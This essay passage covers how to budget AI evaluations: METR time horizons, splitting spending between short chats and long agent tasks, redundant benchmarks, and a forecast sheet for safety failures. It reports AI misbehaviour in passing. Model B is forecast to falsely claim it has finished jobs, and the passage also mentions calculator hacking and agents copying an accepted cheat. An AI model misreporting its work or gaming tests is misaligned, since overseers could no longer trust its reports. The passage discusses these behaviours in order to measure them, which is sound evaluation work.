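AI evaluators face a similar choice between a few long agent tasks and many short prompts, and the long tasks are becoming harder to provide. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached about 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best in March 2025.

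Measuring a 27-hour horizon requires some tasks that take people even longer. If three people each attempt 50 tasks of 27 hours to time them, that is already 4,050 hours of work, or about two years for one person. At the current pace, the horizon would reach 54 hours in less than four months and about 270 hours in a year. A set of tasks could easily take longer to build than it stays difficult for AI. Long jobs without checkable answers also need expert graders, who may disagree.

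Still, an evaluator who avoids long tasks because they are expensive may leave out most of the failures. Take the earlier example, in which 95% of uses are short chats that fail 0.1% of the time and 5% are long tasks that fail 5% of the time. Suppose that testing one short chat costs 10 cents and one long task costs $100. A standard result in survey sampling gives the best division of a fixed budget:

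number of tests ∝ share of use × √(p(1 − p)) / √cost

Here p is the failure rate for that kind of use, which the evaluator can estimate roughly from a small trial. The square root of p(1 − p) measures how much the results vary from one test to the next. With $100,000 to spend, the options include these:

| Share of budget spent on long tasks | Short chats | Long tasks | Typical error in the overall rate of 0.345% |
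|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900,000 | 100 | 0.109 points |
| 50% | 500,000 | 500 | 0.049 points |
| 92% | 80,000 | 920 | 0.037 points |
| 99% | 10,000 | 990 | 0.046 points |

The best option spends 92% of the money on testing 5% of the use. The first option runs nearly a million more tests than the last, but its error is more than twice as large.

This calculation assumes that both kinds of test are realistic. Now suppose the evaluator can replace each $100 task with a shortened imitation that costs $1, but the model fails only 3% of the imitations instead of the true 5%. Running more imitations reduces the random error, but the estimate will still be centred 2 points too low. With realistic tasks, chance alone causes a typical error of 2 points after about 120 tasks, and less as the number grows. Beyond about $12,000 of spending, realistic tasks will typically give a more accurate estimate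 than any number of imitations.

An evaluator could use both versions by running the same few hundred jobs in each, measuring the difference, and then using the less realistic version for frequent checks during development. Climate modellers do much the same when they tune a formula against a large-eddy simulation. The evaluator would have to measure the difference again for each new AI model.

An expensive test can also look detailed but leave out what matters to the behaviour being studied. A simulated office might have thousands of emails and a full staff directory, but if no colleague ever answers a question or objects to a change, the evaluator can't learn how an agent responds when colleagues do. Evaluators should spend first on the details that could change the behaviour they are studying.

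### Benchmarks that repeat one another

Evaluators could save some money by dropping benchmarks whose results they can predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found that two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation wherever they had complete sets of scores. The first number roughly measures general ability. The second separates models that are relatively good at coding and long documents from those that are relatively good at web searches and competition mathematics.

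They used this pattern to fill in missing scores. Given a model's results on five benchmarks, mostly in science, reasoning and programming, their method predicted its other scores with a typical error of 3.93 points out of 100. That figure somewhat understates the error, because they chose the five benchmarks using the same data and counted the five known scores as perfect predictions. In a stricter test on 27 models, they used five randomly chosen scores from each model and data only from models released earlier. The typical error was 4.83 points, again counting the known scores as perfect. An error of this size is not large for such data, since changing the software that runs a benchmark can alter a score by more than 5 points.

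A developer who reports 40 good scores has therefore provided fewer than 40 independent pieces of evidence. The formula for related climate models also applies to benchmarks. If the errors in predicting real use from any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, then 40 benchmarks provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

However, when the typical error is 4 points, some predictions can still be off by much more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also caution that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running, because it shows which tasks a model fails and how. For example, a predicted score would not have revealed calculator hacking.

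The savings should come mainly from tests of ability. A benchmark labelled "Safety" was among the five least closely related to general ability. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that scores in mathematics and coding are a poor substitute for measuring misbehaviour directly.

### A forecast sheet

Before a release, an evaluator can put the forecast and its assumptions on one page. Suppose the evaluator wants to predict how often a new model, B, will claim to have finished a job when it hasn't. The evaluator uses the best budget split from the earlier table, and B makes this false claim in 80 of 80,000 short chats and 46 of 920 long tasks.

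| Item | Forecast for model B, first four weeks |
|---|---|
| Rate | 0.345% of uses, or 3,450 per million |
| 90% range | 0.13% to 0.93% |
| Assumed mix of uses | 95% short chats, 5% long tasks |
| Assumed behaviour | B fails as often in real use as in similar tests |
| Untested interactions | Agents that share files or read one another's reports; notes carried from one task to the next |
| Void if the mix changes | Long tasks fall below 3% or rise above 8% of uses |
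| Void if the system changes | The company gives B a new tool or new standing instructions |
| Void if the count is wrong | A random sample of 10,000 real uses contains fewer than 7 or more than 109 failures |

Sampling error alone would give a much narrower 95% range of about 0.27% to 0.42%. The range on the sheet comes from the errors in earlier forecasts. If those forecasts were wrong by a median factor of 1.5, as OpenAI's were for GPT-5.4, and the logarithms of the errors are normally distributed, about 90% of errors would be smaller than a factor of 2.7. The evaluator therefore divides and multiplies 0.345% by 2.7 to get the range. Even this range may be too narrow, because OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21.

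The limits on the count allow for chance in the sample of real uses. If the true rate were at either end of the range, the count would cross the nearer limit less than 5% of the time. Watson-Parris and colleagues similarly use the observed warming since 2014 to identify climate models that are inconsistent with it, but they don't rank models by this one number.

The separate limit on the mix of uses is meant to catch compensating errors. If long tasks turned out to be 10% of uses but failed only 2.5% of the time, the overall failure rate would be 0.34%, almost exactly as forecast. Both assumptions about long tasks would still be wrong by a factor of two, and the next forecast based on them could be badly wrong.

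The evaluator can't give a failure rate for the untested interactions, but can calculate how high it would have to be to make the forecast wrong. If agents that share files made up 1% of uses, they would have to fail nearly 60% of the time to push the overall rate above 0.93%, provided everything else went as predicted. If they made up 5% of uses, a 12% failure rate would do the same. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, so neither rate can be ruled out. An evaluator who expects many customers to use B in teams should test some teams before publishing the sheet.
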